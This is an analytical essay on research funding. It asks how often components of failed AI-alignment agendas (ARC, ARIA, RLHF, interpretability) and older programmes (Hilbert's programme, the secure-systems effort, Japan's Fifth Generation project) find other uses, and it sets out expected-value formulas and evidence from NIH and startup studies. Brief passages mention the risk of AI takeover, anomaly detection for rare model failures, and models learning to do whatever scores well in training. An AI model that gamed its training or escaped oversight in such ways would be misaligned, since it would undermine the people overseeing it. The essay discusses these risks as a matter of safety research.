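The government's computer security centre endorsed three sets of proof tools for A1 work, but not the tool that was most successful later. Endorsement meant that the developers had to adapt their tools to Multics, an ageing shared operating system, and that the tools became subject to export controls. Stephen Walker, the defence official who had done most to create the centre, thought the government was killing the technology it wanted to promote.

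| Tool | Role in the secure-systems effort | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Boyer and Moore's prover | Automated SRI's early proofs | Became ACL2, which chip companies adopted |
| SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology | Endorsed for A1 | Led to SRI's prover PVS, used on a Rockwell Collins processor in the 1990s |
| Gypsy | Endorsed for A1; used to verify a network program of over 4,000 lines | Little outside its developers' circle |
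| Formal Development Methodology | Endorsed for A1; used on the A1 network system Blacker | Little outside the secure-systems effort |

Boyer and Moore's prover had to change a great deal before companies wanted it. From 1974 a user could guide it to a hard theorem by having it prove smaller results first. Early critics thought it irrelevant because it proved theorems about programs in Lisp, while serious applications used other languages, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*. In 1989 Boyer and Moore created ACL2 by replacing their own slow version of Lisp with part of the standard language, so that engineers could run a model of a chip as well as prove theorems about it.

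In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Moore and others then used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division operations of a rival chip, AMD's K5, were correct, according to the encyclopedia entry *J Strother Moore*. That was more than 20 years after the first version of the prover. According to Franz Inc., which sells Lisp software, companies including Centaur, IBM and Rockwell Collins have also applied ACL2 to commercial designs.

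The security effort deserves a modest share of the credit for ACL2. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the prover as the key tool for automating proofs in SRI's early work, which several government agencies funded because they wanted secure computers. On this reading, security money supported the prover during years when it had few other customers. But Moore, in *The Edinburgh Pure Lisp Theorem Prover*, traces many of ACL2's basic techniques to 1972 and 1973, before PSOS began, when he and Boyer were already trying to verify programs in Edinburgh. So the security effort did not create the tool, though it probably sped up its improvement. It deserves very little credit for the decision to use ACL2 on chips, which followed from an expensive mistake at Intel.

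Several design ideas also returned. PSOS controlled access with *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and permit its use. Neumann and Watson (2010) proposed building capabilities into modern processors, 30 years after the final PSOS report, and the chip designer Arm produced prototypes based on such work in 2022. The VAX kernel could run several operating systems side by side in isolation, which is now common in data centres. Karger, who had helped develop the VAX kernel, compared newer software of this type with it in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) later drew design lessons from it in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*. The comparison is weak evidence that the newer software descends from the VAX kernel, because IBM had sold software for running several operating systems on one machine since the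 early 1970s.

Much of the effort was lost. Nobody bought the VAX kernel or completed PSOS, and verified kernels did not become practical until seL4, almost 30 years after the PSOS report. Karger and Schell (2002) judged in *Thirty Years Later* that Multics, which the Air Force had tested for weaknesses in the early 1970s, was still more secure than the systems in use in 2002. A failed programme can also make its surviving parts harder to sell. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes the US standards agency on formal methods' reputation for "taking far too long" and needing a PhD to use.

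### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) describes it as an attempt to leapfrog Western computing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Many of them came from Japanese computer companies to work at a new institute, ICOT.

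According to Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, ICOT's two main goals were to develop tools for programs that reason with knowledge, and to make those programs fast by running them on many processors at once. Its planners expected demand for such programs to grow through the 1990s. They hoped that the resulting computers would eventually reason, learn and converse with people.

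ICOT tried to connect these goals through *logic programming*, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for answers. Suppose a program contains the facts that Anna is a parent of Ben and Clara and that Clara is a parent of David, along with the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. To check whether Anna is David's grandparent, the computer may try Ben first, find that he has no children, then go back and succeed with Clara. Logic programs seemed ideal for parallel machines because different processors could check Ben and Clara at the same time.

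But keeping track of every possible path across hundreds of processors is difficult. ICOT's parallel language, KL1, avoided the problem by committing to one option and discarding the rest. If a KL1 program commits to Ben, it cannot go back and try Clara unless the programmer has written the search explicitly. This made KL1 good for coordinating parallel work, but it lost much of the automatic reasoning that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

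ICOT nevertheless finished most of what it set out to build. It built a series of parallel inference machines, an operating system for them called PIMOS, and a working compiler for KL1. Japan's IPSJ Computer Museum calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. The programme failed because it assumed these parts would together make an intelligent machine. Fast inference does not supply the knowledge to reason with, which people had to enter by hand.

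The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary processors that kept getting faster. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, a special machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in five years. After ten years, the planned length of the project, ordinary processors would be about 100 times faster than at the start. Ordinary workstations also ran all the other software that customers wanted.

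### What outlived the project

ICOT released its software for free, and its researchers wrote a version of KL1 that ran on ordinary Unix computers. KL1 no longer needed special hardware, but programmers outside the research community had little reason to switch to it. ICOT's theorem prover was more clearly successful. In the early 1990s, mathematicians and computer scientists used it to settle open questions about quasigroups, which are tables where each symbol appears once in every row and column.

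The project's strongest claim to lasting influence is in *concurrent logic programming*, the family of languages to which KL1 belongs. The Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) credits the project with a significant contribution to this field, and ICOT's Kazunori Ueda designed the language on which KL1 was based. But Keith Clark and Steve Gregory at Imperial College London had published an early language of this kind in 1981, before the project began, so ICOT supplied money, staff and large test programs for an idea that already existed. Erlang, a successful language for telephone exchanges, also divides work among many small processes, but its resemblance to KL1 does not establish that the project influenced it. Erlang's creators at the Swedish company Ericsson first implemented it in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but they had their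 own reasons for wanting such processes.

There is a similar disagreement about parallel computing. The Boston Global Forum describes the project as ahead of its time, and today's AI does run on huge numbers of parallel processors. But those processors mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and they were developed from graphics chips for computer games. The Fifth Generation planners correctly expected AI to need parallel hardware, but they were wrong about what it would compute.

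The people the project trained are harder to trace than the software. Ueda became a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, where he continued to design languages, and many engineers returned to the companies that had sent them. ICOT also attracted foreign researchers such as Tick, who recalls in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that he held the first grant in a visitors' programme run with the US National Science Foundation and then took a visiting chair at the University of Tokyo. Companies would have trained many of the same engineers anyway, so the project's contribution is what they learned at ICOT beyond what they would have learned at Fujitsu or Hitachi.

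Japan's next large computing project, Real World Computing, focused more on pattern recognition and neural networks. The parallel inference machines had no commercial successors, though ICOT gave some of the machines to universities. PIMOS depended on ICOT's special hardware, so it had no future once those machines became obsolete.

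## How often components found other uses

The table applies the four questions to the components of the alignment agendas and the three older programmes. Components with clear outside users come first, then finished ones with few or none, then unfinished ones. The last three rows are proof tools that never depended on an agenda that failed, so they don't belong in the count.

| Component | Finished? | Outside users? | Better than the baseline? | Would others have built it? |
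|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (amplification) | Yes | Many | Disputed | Probably |
| Elicit (amplification) | Yes | Many | Unproven | Yes |
| PRM800K and MATH-500 (amplification) | Yes | Many | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders (interpretability) | Yes | Many | Not for known concepts | Partly |
| Theory of computability (Hilbert) | Yes | Many | Had no rival | Perhaps much later |
| Natural deduction and sequent calculus (Hilbert) | Yes | Many | Unclear | Unclear |
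| Boyer and Moore's prover (secure systems) | Yes | Chip companies | Probably | Yes, more slowly |
| SRI's methodology, later PVS (secure systems) | Yes | Some | Unclear | Unclear |
| ICOT's theorem prover (Fifth Generation) | Yes | Some | On some problems | Unclear |
| ARC's estimators for language models | Yes | None found | No | Yes |
| ARC's estimator for random networks | Yes | None found | Only on random networks | Unlikely soon |
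| EleutherAI's Alice and Bob questions | Yes | Few, if any | Does not apply | Unlikely |
| Ought's film-review data | Yes | Few, if any | Does not apply | Unlikely |
| Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer | Yes | Few | No | Yes |
| Ought's forecasting library, Ergo | Yes | Few | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's book summariser (amplification) | Yes | Few, if any | No longer | Yes |
| Supply-chain models (ARIA) | Yes | Perhaps a few | Untested | Unclear |
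| Epsilon substitution (Hilbert) | Yes | Few | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bell and LaPadula's definition (secure systems) | Yes | Mostly military | Disputed | Unclear |
| Gypsy and the Formal Development Methodology (secure systems) | Yes | Few | Unclear | Unclear |
| Parallel inference machines and PIMOS (Fifth Generation) | Yes | Few | No | Unlikely |
| KL1 (Fifth Generation) | Yes | Few | No | Partly |
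| ARIA's modelling languages | Under way | None yet | Too early | Partly |
| ARIA's verifier and its infrastructure | Under way | None yet | Too early | Partly |
| ARIA's AI for writing models and proofs | Cancelled | None | Unlikely | Largely |
| ARIA's gatekeeper | No | None | Untested | Unlikely soon |
| ARC's other three required parts | No | None | Untested | Unlikely soon |
| ARC's mechanistic anomaly detector | No | None | Untested | Only simpler ones |
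| PSOS and the UCLA kernel (secure systems) | No | None | Untested | Decades later |
| VAX kernel (secure systems) | Nearly | None | Untested | Partly |
| seL4 | Yes | Many | Probably | Yes |
| CompCert | Yes | Many | Yes | Yes |
| AI proof tools of 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Many | Yes | Yes, months later |

Nine of the 30 rows counted have clear outside users. Another 13 are finished but have few or no outside users. The other eight are unfinished, though ARIA is still working on two of them.

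Five of the finished components did worse than a baseline: ARC's estimators for language models, the Interactive Composition Explorer, the book summariser, the parallel inference machines and KL1. For the Explorer and KL1, the only evidence of this is that programmers chose something else. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a baseline, but only at detecting known concepts.

Other people would probably have built eight of the components within a few years, or were already building them. The eight include RLHF, Elicit, PRM800K and Boyer and Moore's prover, which are also among the nine components with outside users.

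No alignment component does well on all four questions, because the popular ones either had a strong rival or someone would soon have developed an equivalent. The theory of computability does best overall, partly because it had no rival.

### What the used components have in common

All nine components with outside users work without the rest of their plans, but so do most of the 13 that outsiders ignored. For example, anyone can download Ought's film-review judgments, and ICOT gave KL1 away. The main difference was that people outside already had problems the nine could solve. Developers wanted chatbots that gave answers people liked, scientists wanted help reading papers, and chip companies had seen how much a division error cost Intel.

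Many of the nine components also changed before outsiders adopted them. RLHF left out the AI helpers that amplification called for, Boyer and Moore replaced their own version of Lisp with a standard one, and SRI's methodology led to a different prover. These changes took years of further funded work, and such work didn't guarantee success. ICOT also rewrote KL1 for ordinary computers, but it still attracted few users.

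The unfinished components tend to come late in their plans, as ARIA's gatekeeper did. The exception is ARIA's machine-learning part, which ARIA cancelled because of progress elsewhere.

The nine cases differ greatly in how long they took. RLHF went from Christiano's first work on it at OpenAI to ChatGPT in about five years, but Boyer and Moore's prover took more than 20 to be applied to a commercial chip. They also differ in what survived. Hilbert's programme left ideas, which need no maintenance, while PIMOS disappeared with the machines it ran on.

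### Why nine in 30 is not a success rate

People are more likely to remember components that found a use. Suppose research programmes produced 1,000 components and only 50 found outside users. If historians record all 50 but only one in eight of the rest, the record contains about 170 components, and about 30% of them found outside users, compared with a true rate of 5%.

Arguments for public research in general have the same problem. Dyevre (2024) mentions two popular examples, the US Department of Energy's work on lithium-iron batteries in the 1970s and NASA's work on growing plants in space, which vertical farms now build on. He notes that many people regard such stories as cherry-picked from an inefficient system.

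Even if the 30 rows were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the rows come from a handful of programmes, and rows from the same programme share staff, funders and luck.

The share also depends on how one divides the work into rows. Three rows combine parts that had the same outcome. Giving each of those parts its own row would add four failures and reduce the share from 30% to 26%.

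Unfinished programmes also lower the share. Nine rows come from ARIA and ARC, which are still working, and none of those nine has clear outside users yet. Excluding them raises the share to 43%. Boyer and Moore's prover would have counted as a tool with few outside users twenty years after it was created.

### Following every grant forward

A better way to estimate a rate is to list every project, including those that led nowhere, and find out what came of each. The largest studies of this kind cover medical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

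Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, followed 365,380 grants, almost all that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. They matched the grants to papers that acknowledged them, then looked for company patents that cited those papers. About 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually held by a university or hospital, while 31% produced research that companies cited in their own patents.

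That 31% is close to the 30% in the table only by coincidence. A grant counted toward the 31% if a single company patent cited one of its papers, a much lower standard than having regular users. Only 5% of grants produced research cited in a patent on a marketed drug.

Starting with the approved drugs gives a very different impression. An earlier study by Sampat and Lichtenberg found that more than 40% of the drugs approved between 1988 and 2005 had a patent citing NIH-funded work. Both figures can be right, because a few thousand drug patents draw on a small part of a very large body of research.

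Companies cited research from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others, so a grant's aim made little difference. This is mild evidence that, at least in medicine, the results of practical projects aren't used much more often than those of theoretical ones.

Citations are imperfect evidence. Companies cite papers partly for legal reasons, and a patent may leave out an idea that its inventor picked up at a conference or while training in an NIH-funded laboratory. The citing company might also have paid for similar research itself.

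### Using luck to find what the money changed

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, examined what would have happened without the grants. The NIH ranks applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, so those just above the cut-off are about as promising as those just below. Suppose cancer research on cell signalling has six applications near the cut-off one year. On average, three would be funded, so if four are, the extra grant is mostly luck.

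Azoulay and colleagues calculated this luck for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. They then counted all later company patents on related subjects, including those that cited no NIH research. If public money only replaced company money, the total would stay the same.

An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents. The margin of error is wide, from about zero to just over five, because the method uses only the part of the funding that was due to luck. A simpler comparison using all changes in funding gave 3.2 with a much smaller margin, but that figure is more likely to reflect money going to fields that were already promising.

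An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced about 1.4 patents for the disease the NIH meant to study and 2.2 for other diseases. These are separate estimates and add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, but they suggest that over half of the benefit goes to diseases other than the intended one. Most of the patents are minor. The same money produced only about 0.08 extra patents on drugs that reached late-stage trials or the market.

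*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studies Department of Energy grants to small firms for inventions the department has requested. Some US states add 25% to 100% to the award, so otherwise similar projects get different amounts depending on the firm's state. As long as states don't choose these policies because of trends in particular technologies, the extra money works like the NIH's lucky grants.

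Myers and Lanahan sorted patents into about 10,000 technical classes and compared the wording of each class with the wording of the department's requests. This let them look for effects in distant fields without relying on citations. Myers (2023) reports in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, that each extra $1 million led to about 2.9 patents worldwide. The firms that received the grants produced 26% of these patents, so other inventors produced about three for every one of theirs.

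About 37% of the extra patents were in classes close to the department's request, 40% were at a medium distance and 23% were far away. Tracing acknowledgements and citations would have missed about half of the spillovers. The table of components probably misses some uses in a similar way, since it relies on visible users and documented borrowing. It doesn't record cases where an engineer learned something from a failed project and used it elsewhere.

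### Projects that failed

The NIH and energy studies cover all grants, whether or not the projects succeeded. Startups that shut down are a closer match for a failed agenda, because the whole company fails but its inventions remain.

Carlos Serrano and Rosemarie Ziedonis traced 1,766 patents from 285 technology startups that closed between 1988 and 2008, according to the US think tank ITIF (2018). Other companies eventually bought about 70% of the patents, most often within a year. The share was 86% in semiconductors, 74% in software and 61% in medical devices. *How Redeployable are Patent Assets?*, an early version of the study, adds that the patents stayed in force long after the startups had closed because somebody kept paying the renewal fees.

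*Do patent assets have a second life when startups fail?* (Serrano and Ziedonis, 2025) covers 264 venture-backed startups. Some patents changed hands alone, and others moved to a new company along with their inventors. How easily the patents sold depended on how active the market was for patents of that kind and how closely their value was tied to the original firm.

Seventy percent is far too high a figure for the parts of a failed alignment agenda. It comes from startups whose inventions had already impressed investors and patent examiners, and it leaves out startups that never obtained a patent. A company may also buy a patent only for protection in a lawsuit, without using the invention. Startups can run out of money even when their technology works, so the closest comparison is an agenda dropped by its backers, such as Superalignment. The comparison doesn't cover parts that proved impossible,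 because they couldn't be sold.

Failed drugs are a harder test, because a second use has to work in patients. Viagra began as a treatment for chest pain, and advocates of repurposing have claimed success rates between 30% and 75%. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that no data supported those estimates. A study co-written by one of its researchers, Nektarios Oraiopoulos, followed 834 drug candidates that began clinical trials between 1980 and 2012. It found a low success rate for repurposing, and most of the successes were in the same area of medicine as the drug's original use.

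### How far the figures apply to alignment

None of these studies measures how often a component of a failed conjunctive agenda finds another use. The NIH figures show the effect of slightly more funding in a field where hundreds of drug companies are looking for ideas. ARC's work on random networks has far fewer potential users, while RLHF had several companies ready to use it as soon as it worked. A single rate for all alignment components would therefore misrepresent most of them, just as an average for startups obscures the difference between semiconductors and medical devices.

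Patents are also a poor measure of what alignment research leaves behind. ICOT's theorem prover, PRM800K and the Alice and Bob questions are free to use, so a patent count would miss most of their value. Patents don't measure safety either. If OpenAI had patented RLHF and hundreds of companies had built on it, the method would look like a great success in this kind of study, but Christiano and Habryka would still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

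Some of the patterns probably carry over. Outside uses are common, but most are near the original purpose. Repurposed drugs usually stay in the same area of medicine, patents from failed startups mostly go to firms in the same sector, and about three quarters of the patents from the energy grants were at a close or medium distance. The NIH result is a partial exception, although two diseases can share the same cell biology. In the table, too, Boyer and Moore's prover went from proving properties of software to properties of chips, and RLHF remained a way of training AI models.

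For alignment research, the nearest users are mostly AI companies, which often have their own reasons to build something similar.

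## Whether funders should count standalone value

Companies would have built many alignment components for their own reasons, so a funder cannot credit an agenda with the full value of every component it might leave behind. But if two agendas are otherwise equally promising and only one would leave a working tool if it failed, ignoring that difference would be a mistake.

### Adding the leftovers to the main payoff

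The expected value of an agenda is

P·V + Σ (q − P)·a·c·v − cost.

P is the chance that the whole agenda works, and V is what that would be worth. The sum covers every part. For each part, q is the chance that the team finishes it, a is the chance that outsiders then adopt it, c is its counterfactual share, and v is its standalone value before those two discounts.

The term q − P is the chance that the team finishes a part and the whole still fails. If an agenda has three independent parts, each with a 50% chance of being finished, then in 1,000 attempts the team would finish any given part about 500 times. In about 125 of those, it would also finish the other two, and the whole would work. In the other 375, the part would be finished but the whole would fail. The subtraction is right even if the parts are not independent, because the whole can't work without this part. It also prevents double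 counting, since V already includes anything outsiders do with the parts when the whole works.

If V is 100 and each of the three parts of this agenda, A, has a standalone value of 4, the main payoff contributes 12.5 and each part adds 0.375 × 4, or 1.5. A therefore scores 17 if the funder counts standalone value in full. Agenda B has the same V and two independent parts, each with a 40% chance of success and no standalone value, so it scores 16. If the two agendas cost the same, standalone value puts A ahead, but only while the discounts on that value are small.

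| a × c for A's parts | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 16 |
| 78% | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 14.75 | 16 |
| 10% | 12.95 | 16 |

A part would need something like a 90% chance of adoption and an 87% counterfactual share to reach 78%. This combination is rare because demand for a part makes adoption likely but also attracts other builders. RLHF became standard, but if others would have developed it a year later, its counterfactual share over ten years is 10%. Nobody else seemed likely to collect Ought's film-review judgments, but hardly anyone uses them.

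The result also depends on how v compares with V. If each of A's parts were worth 10, A would overtake B once a × c passed 31%. But a funder who thinks a working agenda would help prevent a catastrophe will rarely value a leftover tool at a tenth of the agenda's value.

Standalone value can also be negative. Suppose outsiders would use A's third part mainly to build more powerful AI sooner, and its v is −12. With no discounts, the other two parts add 3 and the third subtracts 4.5, so A scores 11. That is less than the 12.5 it would score if nobody used any of the parts. Someone who shares Habryka's view of RLHF would give RLHF a negative v.

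The discounts shrink harms as well as benefits, and a team can lower *a* for a dangerous part by keeping it private until the rest is ready. But if that part gets out and speeds up AI progress, the team has less time to finish the others, so *P* also falls.

Adding up the parts' values also ignores how the parts affect each other's value. ARIA's proof database would be worth much less without its modelling languages, and two tools that do the same job are worth little more than one.

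### The goal between the parts and the whole

Some results are larger than a single part of an agenda but smaller than the whole. One is the formal theory of approximate explanations that Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, defended against Matolcsi. Hilton expects the theory to be useful for much the same reason that completely reverse-engineering a network would be.

Matolcsi objected that the theory still needs the hardest unsolved part of ARC's plan, a way to tell brute facts from facts that need an explanation. Suppose a model stores the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory connecting them. A search that scores higher for deeper explanations might use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity and never explain why the model behaves well in tests. ARC could avoid the problem by explaining networks one at a time on purely mathematical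 tasks, but Matolcsi saw little value in that.

Hilton conceded the point after he and others looked for a useful application that would avoid the problem. The only candidate they found was estimating rare failures when both the inputs and the catastrophe are defined mathematically. They didn't find it compelling, partly because the restriction excludes most real uses and partly because the model would still have learned from real-world data.

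The formula shows why this concession matters. Suppose the hardest part has a 15% chance of success, the other parts together have a two-in-three chance, and the two are independent. The whole agenda then succeeds 10% of the time. If the intermediate goal needs only the hardest part, ARC reaches it 15% of the time, but reaches it without the whole agenda succeeding only 5% of the time. Even a very valuable intermediate result adds little if it is barely more likely than the success of the whole agenda.

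Hilton still thought the problem of brute facts would become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, though he moved towards studying both at once. Matolcsi said he would change his mind if ARC found one method that explained several small networks doing different mathematical tasks. He would be extremely impressed and would hope the method could extend to realistic models.

Hilton and Matolcsi agree that lucky by-products are not the best reason to pursue the agenda, though they are part of Hilton's motivation. The formula supports this if the full plan has almost no chance of working, as Matolcsi believes. With P at zero, the formula becomes the sum of q·a·c·v minus cost, which is how a funder would score a set of unrelated small projects. The agenda's parts then have to compete with projects that were chosen because somebody needed them.

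*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay from the alignment company Conjecture, uses the term "productive mistakes" for ideas that fail but turn out to contain part of a solution. Its author wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but wants more work on many of them. The essay points out that computer science grew out of an arid debate about the foundations of mathematics, and that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less well than the old one.

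One commenter replied that these histories are the wrong comparison, because alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem and their ideas must be "useful for this". The formula can account for this objection if v measures only what the funder cares about. A foundation that wants to prevent AI catastrophe might give Elicit a v close to zero, while a government agency that supports science could reasonably give it a high v, even if both agree about how many scientists use it and how much time they save.

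Another commenter pointed out that proving a problem unsolvable is also useful, because people can then stop trying to solve it. The formula leaves this out. Gödel's result didn't complete any part of Hilbert's plan, but it saved mathematicians from looking for a single complete system.

### Shared subproblems and rare large successes

Some researchers avoid choosing between the success of a whole agenda and the standalone value of its parts by working on subproblems that many plans share. One alignment researcher expects most important progress on foundations to come from these subproblems, since solving one opens up several new strategies. He started studying how minds form abstract concepts because of a theoretical question about agents, but thinks the results may also help people build interpretability tools. He is sceptical of work that serves only one plan, because a result that doesn't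 carry over to similar strategies is unlikely to be robust.

A component that solves a subproblem shared by several safety plans has a good chance of being used for safety even if its own agenda fails, so even a narrowly focused funder can count that value. The advantage is smaller if other people are already working on the subproblem, because more of the work would happen without the funder. Plans that share a subproblem may also fail for the same reason. Christiano thinks the main attempts to shape how models generalise are highly correlated, since they would all fail if very capable models robustly learned to do whatever scores well in training.

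Another commenter in the same discussion defended work that produces benefits only after long effort, such as defining what an agent is. The commenter saw the alternative as work with quick but unsatisfactory benefits, such as containment methods that might gain a few weeks.

Funders who practise *hits-based giving* also accept long odds and expect a few very large successes to supply most of their impact. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. Its post *Hits-Based Giving* values a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

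A funder who accepts many failures for the sake of one great success still has reason to count the parts left over from failed agendas, because a few of those parts are great successes themselves. If 19 parts in 20 are worthless to outsiders and one is worth 80, the average is 4, the figure for agenda A. Averages like this are very hard to estimate from past agendas, because they depend on whether the sample includes something like the theory of computability.

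Coefficient Giving considers the best and worst plausible cases and aims for projects where "even partial success could be highly valuable". It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk work when a riskier option has a higher estimated value.

### Christiano's estimate for ARC

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals correspond roughly to three of the four parts that ARC's plan requires, all but the definition of good behaviour, so the 10% is the chance of several parts succeeding together.

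Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. ARC also needs them to be not much harder to find than the networks are to train, and he thinks that is less likely than not.

Counting "other smaller paths to impact", he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano's 2% total includes the smaller paths, but he doesn't say how much they contribute. To work that out, a reader would need to know how much ARC's work raises the chance of success and how much success would reduce the risk. Christiano says only that the work raises the chance "significantly" and that success would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot". If the work raises the chance by four percentage points and success would halve the risk, the main path accounts for the whole 2%. If the work raises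 the chance by two points and success would still halve the risk, the main path accounts for half of the total and the smaller paths for the other half.

His 10% can't be used alone either, because it is the chance that ARC succeeds, while the total covers only the difference ARC's work makes. He also doesn't list the "smaller paths", so it is unclear how much of their value is standalone. They could include partial results that help only if ARC or a successor continues the agenda.

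Partial results from ARC's agenda may also be useful in different circumstances from those its full success is meant for. Christiano describes ARC's work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that at 20 to 30%. In the other 70 to 80% of cases, those methods could work in principle, but he thinks developers might still apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. A better estimator of rare failures could help developers in those cases, even if it fell far short of ARC's goals.

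These are the guesses of one person, ARC's leader, who was recruiting staff for ARC in the same post. They do show that he counts partial benefits but doesn't rely on them alone to make the case.

Parts of an agenda that are useful on their own could also do harm. ARC's most valuable component might be its most dangerous if a commenter on *Returning to ARC* is right. The commenter warned that anyone who found greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks could probably use them to build systems that do the same tasks much more efficiently.

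### The right to stop

Funders can pay for one stage of an agenda, look at the results and decide whether to continue. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) works out how much this loosens the test for starting. A funder that must commit to the whole project should go ahead only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If it can stop partway, it can reasonably start with much worse expectations, because it will abandon most of the projects that are going badly before paying for the remaining stages.

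Suppose a project would cost £10 million to complete, and the funder's uncertainty about its benefit has a standard deviation of £10 million. Under Roberts and Weitzman's rule, the funder should start even if it expects a benefit of only just over £3 million. If the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the cost, starting can be right even when the expected benefit is negative. They compare this with paying for a seismographic test before deciding whether to build an oil rig, which may be worth the cost even if the average well loses money.

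Their rule rests on the strong assumptions that the uncertainty follows a bell curve and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the funder reviews the project continuously. They also assume that a project earns nothing unless it is completed, which means every v is zero. Their rule is therefore, if anything, too strict for an agenda whose parts are useful on their own.

Standalone value also affects when a funder should stop. If agenda A's team builds its parts in order and one fails, the whole can no longer work, so the next part is worth building only for its standalone value. That part has a 50% chance of success and a v of 4, so the funder should continue only if it costs less than 2. If a × c is 50%, the limit falls to 1. Parts the team has already finished shouldn't affect this decision, because the funder keeps them either way.

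Suppose each part costs 3. Building all three even if one fails costs 9 and leaves A with a net value of 8. Stopping at the first failure lowers the expected cost to 5.25. It also lowers the expected value of the leftovers from 4.5 to 2, but A's net value still rises to 9.25. With these figures, a funder saves more by stopping than the extra leftovers are worth.

Drug companies save far more by stopping than the 42% saved in the example. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) gives a rough calculation in which 93% of drugs fail and late-stage trials account for 80% of the cost, so abandoning failures before those trials saves about 74%. This overstates the saving, because some drugs fail during the late-stage trials, after the company has paid for them. Alignment agendas would probably save less, since most of their cost is salaries, which don't rise sharply at the end.

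Programme managers at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, can quickly end a project that fails to make progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied the agency's internal data and found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

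Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Staff may have cut the weaker projects, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agenda stopped halfway will leave half of its useful parts. A team that planned a smaller project could have chosen parts it had time to finish.

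The option to stop funding a project is worth more when failure shows up early. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months, and ARC is prepared to give up on methods that don't scale as well as training. Finding out that early would make even a 10% chance of success cheaper to pursue than it looks, provided that ARC and its funders do stop when the results are bad.

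### How counting leftovers can go wrong

A team with a weak plan can always promise useful by-products, and the promise is easy to inflate because the funder multiplies several guesses together. Suppose each of A's parts really has a v of 4, a 50% chance of adoption and a 50% counterfactual share. The leftovers add 1.1 to A's score, bringing it to 13.6. If the applicants overstate each of those three figures by half, the leftovers seem to add 3.8, and A appears to score 16.3, just above B's 16.

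Leaving standalone value out of the score wouldn't remove the temptation to exaggerate, because applicants can inflate the main payoff just as easily. If they give each part a 55% chance instead of 50%, P rises from 12.5% to 16.6%, and A's score rises by about 4 before counting any leftovers. Such a mistake could be innocent, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several steps will all succeed. Claims about leftovers are also easier to check. A funder can ask a tool's intended users whether they would use it, and compare it with what they use now. It can't check in the same way whether a complete theory of neural networks would prevent a catastrophe.

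Funders can also compare the parts that would remain useful if an agenda failed with a project that aims only at those parts. If applicants defend an agenda mainly by pointing to its proof checker, the funder should ask how much a good team would charge to build just the proof checker. If the agenda would cost more, its P·V must be high enough to justify the difference.

Counting standalone value may also encourage teams to start with the easy, reusable parts. Suppose an agenda has an easy part with a 90% chance of success and a hard part with a 20% chance, and each costs £1 million. The whole agenda has an 18% chance of success in either order. If the team stops when a part fails, it spends £1.2 million on average starting with the hard part and £1.9 million starting with the easy one. Starting with the easy part also gives it a 72% chance of finishing that part but having no working agenda.

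Starting with the easy part makes a team's results look better, since it usually has something to show, but it costs the funder £700,000 more on average. Paying that much for the 72% chance is worthwhile only if the easy part is worth nearly £1 million without the agenda, which is about what it costs to build. A funder who starts with the hard part can still fund the easy part later if it is worth that much. The order matters even more when AI is advancing quickly and the team may not have time to reach the hard part.

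ARC has mostly started with what it considers the hard part. Christiano says it has spent little time recently on using explanations to define better training goals, because he expects that finding explanations at all will be the main bottleneck. This makes ARC less likely to leave reusable tools, but more likely to find out early whether its agenda works. A funder that gave standalone value too much weight might push ARC to start with easier parts instead.

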